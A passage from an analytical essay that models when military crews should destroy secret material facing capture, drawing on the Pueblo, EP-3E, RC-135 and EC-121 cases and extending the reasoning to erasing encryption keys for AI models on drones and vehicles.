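Keeping the papers is better only if the plane reaches a friendly airfield, and even then the advantage is small. The greater drawback of throwing them out was the danger at the open hatch. A better rule would apply before the crew knows how the flight will end. For example, once the crew can no longer count on reaching a friendly airfield, it could start throwing out everything it does not need to fly the plane or call for help.

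### How likely capture must be

A simple model can show how much evidence of danger a crew needs before it acts. It uses four quantities:

- *p* is the probability of capture.
- *L* is the loss if the captor gets everything intact.
- *q* is the fraction of that loss that the crew would prevent by starting destruction now.
- *C* is the cost of destroying everything if no capture follows.

If capture follows, destruction saves *qL*. This happens with probability *p*, so the average saving is *pqL*. If no capture follows, destruction costs *C*, so the average cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The crew should destroy the material when

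*pqL* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *qL*).

If losing everything to a captor would be nine times as bad as destroying it needlessly, then *L* = 9 and *C* = 1. If the crew has time to destroy everything, *q* = 1 and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If it has time to prevent only half the loss, *q* = 0.5 and the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 4.5), or about 18 per cent. If the crew can destroy everything and needless destruction is only a tenth as bad as first assumed, *C* = 0.1 and the threshold falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 9), or about 1 per cent.

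In the first case, the crew should start destroying material while there is still a 90 per cent chance that it will not be captured. A crew that always acted at exactly that threshold would destroy its material needlessly nine times for every real capture. At the 1 per cent threshold, it would do so 99 times. Commanders who treat every false alarm as a mistake will teach their crews to wait too long.

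Nobody can measure *L* or *C* precisely for a real ship, but some decisions do not require precision. The Pueblo's crew had no use for its expired keys, so *C* was practically zero for those keys, and so was the threshold. The crew should therefore have burned them in port, whatever the chance of capture.

### What waiting costs

Delay reduces *q*. Suppose a crew needs an hour to destroy everything, works at a steady rate, and expects any boarding to come in an hour. With *L* = 9 and *C* = 1, the threshold rises as follows.

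| Minutes left when destruction starts | Fraction of the loss prevented (*q*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 18% |
| 15 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 53% |

A crew that waits may therefore see the danger grow and still be unsure whether to act, because it now has less to gain. Starting late is still worthwhile when boarders are climbing over the side, because capture is nearly certain and the crew can keep even a tenth of the secrets from the captors. A crew that destroys its most important material first also loses less by starting late than the table suggests.

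The formula assumes that the crew must destroy the material now or not at all, but a crew can often wait for better information. Suppose the crew in the table will know for certain in 20 minutes whether the other ship intends to board. If it waits and learns that the ship does, it will have time to destroy only two-thirds of the material and will lose a third of *L*, which is 3. The average loss from waiting is therefore 3*p*, compared with 1 − *p* from destroying everything now. These are equal when *p* is 25 per cent, so the crew should wait if the chance of capture is below that, even though the formula's threshold is 10 per cent.

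This is the best defence of Bucher's delay, but he had no reason to expect a clear answer early enough. Gunfire was the clearest sign that the North Koreans were serious, and it also made burning papers on deck much harder.

The model also assumes that destruction does not affect the chance of capture. Bucher delayed the general alarm because he feared provoking the North Koreans. The sight of smoke and bags going overboard might similarly convince an undecided captor that a ship is worth taking, or that nothing valuable will be left. A captain cannot easily tell which is more likely, but can start with destruction that can't be seen from outside the ship.

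Some costs arise whether or not capture follows. For example, a crew that smashes its radio can't use it to call for help. The condition for destroying the radio is then *pqL* > *C*, which raises the first threshold only from 10 to 11 per cent. A more serious problem is that *C* may include lives, which are hard to weigh against secrets.

Finally, a captain who burns a ship's papers unnecessarily will probably have to explain it to an admiral within days, while most of the harm from acting too late falls on other units and may not appear for years. A captain who decides alone when to act therefore has a reason to wait longer than the Navy would want.

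### Destroying in stages

A crew can make separate decisions about different items aboard. Suppose the crew has time to destroy everything, and the total loss of 9 and cost of 1 break down as follows.

| Material | *L* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired keys | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Reference papers | 4 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Radio and its current key | 2 | 0.9 | 31% |
| Everything at once | 9 | 1 | 10% |

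If the crew has to destroy everything at once, it should wait until the chance of capture reaches 10 per cent. If it can work in stages, it can protect seven-ninths of the value by the time the chance reaches 2 per cent, and keep its radio until capture is much more likely.

The RC-135, a US Air Force plane that flies missions similar to the EP-3E's, had a procedure of this kind in 2001. US Navy and NSA investigators found that its crews divided destruction into two phases. In the preliminary phase, they destroyed material not needed for the mission, such as backup discs, technical manuals and recorded tapes. They also tore up papers and put the pieces in containers. In the complete phase, they threw the pieces out of the safest window or hatch and zeroized the cipher equipment, while the mission supervisor entered a command to overwrite every disk in the drives. The supervisor reported each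 finished step to the pilot over the intercom.

Tearing up paper early makes the second phase faster, because the crew can then throw out in seconds what might have taken many minutes to sort and tear. It does not protect the paper if the plane lands with the pieces aboard. The procedure also let the pilot, the lead electronic warfare officer or the mission supervisor order the destruction. On the EP-3E, the decision rested with Osborn, who was busy flying.

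The disk overwrite was the weak point because it took about three hours. In the 29 minutes between the EP-3E's collision and its landing, an overwrite would have covered only about a sixth of the data. The Air Force wanted to cut the overwrite to less than 30 minutes, but even that would have been very tight. Starting it in the preliminary phase would have allowed more time, but a false alarm would then have wiped disks the crew needed.

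The RC-135 crews also did not rehearse the procedure before take-off or in the air. They reviewed their checklists before each mission, and the intercept operators took a test on emergency procedures every six months. They were better prepared than the EP-3E's crew, but this preparation would not have shown them how long the work took in a damaged plane.

US Marine teams that intercepted signals near enemy lines tied their stages of destruction more directly to the level of danger. When contact with the enemy was "probable", they zeroized the radios and cipher equipment they did not need and began to withdraw. When an attack was "imminent", they destroyed all their classified equipment, including the vehicle, with thermite grenades. These terms are vague, but under them a team needed much stronger evidence to burn a vehicle than to erase a spare radio's key, which is consistent with the model.

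### Erasing a key that the owner can reload

Encryption can reduce *C* for an AI model as well. If a crew overwrites the model and no capture follows, it has no model until someone reinstalls it. If the crew erases only the key and the decrypted copy in working memory, the encrypted file stays on the drive. After a false alarm, someone can reload the key, and the vehicle can use the model again within minutes. If this cuts *C* from 1 to 0.1, the crew can act when the chance of capture is 1 per cent instead of 10.

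The spare key should stay at a base, because a loading device in the same vehicle would be one more thing for the crew to erase. If the crew has to drive back without the model, *C* is higher than 0.1 but probably still much lower than the harm from losing the file.

Waiting until the last moment to erase a key is risky, even though a crew can erase it in less than a second. A shell can kill the operator or cut the power before anyone presses the button, and *q* then falls from 1 to 0 without warning. A crew that can reload the key later gains little by waiting.

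### Triggers for machines without a crew

An unmanned vehicle has nobody aboard to order destruction. Someone nearby can press a button to erase its cryptographic key, an operator can send the erase command by radio, or the vehicle can erase the key automatically when some condition is met.

A person nearby has the best view and can tell a curious farmer from an enemy patrol. Relying on that person suits a ground robot that works alongside soldiers, who could follow a rule like the Marines', but it is little use for a drone that comes down 50 kilometres away.

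A remote operator can combine the drone's camera picture with reports from other units, but the destruction command has to reach the drone. An enemy who wants to capture it intact will probably jam its radio first, so the link is most likely to fail when the operator needs it. The operator may also not know whether the command worked. Controllers had a similar problem in April 1969, when they could not tell whether their warnings had reached the EC-121, the Navy plane that North Korea shot down. If no confirmation arrives, the owner should assume that the drone still has its key.

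The EC-121's loss also shows that a trigger set in advance can come too late. According to Johnson, American controllers used two warning distances for flights near communist countries in Asia. If a hostile fighter headed over water and came within 100 nautical miles, the plane had to move farther from the coast. If the fighter came within 50, the plane had to abandon its mission. On the day of the attack, two North Korean fighters took off at about 13:30. The controllers customarily waited for a second radar sighting before issuing the first warning, and that sighting took eight minutes to arrive. By then the fighters were about 55 miles away. The controllers ordered the plane to abandon its mission at 13:40, and a fighter probably shot it down at 13:47. Waiting for confirmation protected other missions from false alarms, but here it took up nearly half the time between the fighters' takeoff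 and the shootdown.

Designers of automatic triggers face the same choice. Suppose a drone has two sensors, each of which detects 90 per cent of captures and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of other missions, independently of the other. If either sensor can trigger erasure of the key, the drone responds to 99 per cent of captures but has false alarms on about 2 per cent of other missions. If erasure requires both sensors, false alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 of those missions, but the drone responds to only 81 per cent of captures.

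Across 1,000 missions with ten captures, when *L* = 9 and *C* = 1, requiring both sensors to trigger destruction is slightly better than letting either one trigger it, with total losses of about 17 compared with 21. If the owner can reload the key and *C* is 0.1, letting either sensor trigger destruction is far better, with total losses of about 3 compared with 17.

Loss of the radio link is an obvious condition for automatic erasure, but an enemy can make it misleading by jamming. If 100 out of 1,000 flights lose contact for ten minutes and ten of those end in capture, a lost link means a 10 per cent chance of capture, just enough to justify erasure when *C* is 1. If widespread jamming raises the number of flights losing contact to 500 while captures stay at ten, the chance falls to 2 per cent. Erasure is then no longer worthwhile if *C* is 1, but it still is if *C* is 0.1. For a drone designed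 to fly without a link, losing contact is not evidence of capture.

An enemy who knows what triggers destruction can also trigger it deliberately. If a drone fleet erases its keys when it loses contact, an enemy could disable every model by jamming the fleet, without capturing a drone. Similarly, if the Banner's crew had burned its papers whenever a Soviet boat came within 25 yards, the Soviet navy could have ended the patrol just by approaching.

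The best protection is to limit the harm a needless erasure would do. A drone could carry a second, simple model that contains no secrets, perhaps a publicly available one, and use it to fly home after erasing the key to the first. Without such a fallback, erasing a navigation model in flight could bring the drone down in enemy territory, where the captor would get the hardware, though not the model.

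A time limit is harder for an enemy to exploit. A drone on a 40-minute mission could use its own protected clock to erase its key after 50 minutes, so jamming would neither trigger the erasure early nor prevent it. An enemy who captured the drone after 20 minutes would have 30 minutes to extract the key, probably in a field rather than a laboratory. Sensors that detect a crash or tampering could shorten that time.

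These automatic triggers should control only the erasure of keys and working memory. An explosive or incendiary charge could also destroy the drive, but a false alarm might injure the soldiers carrying the drone, and reloading a key would not restore the drive. A person should decide whether to fire the charge, even if some drones then reach the enemy with their encrypted files intact.
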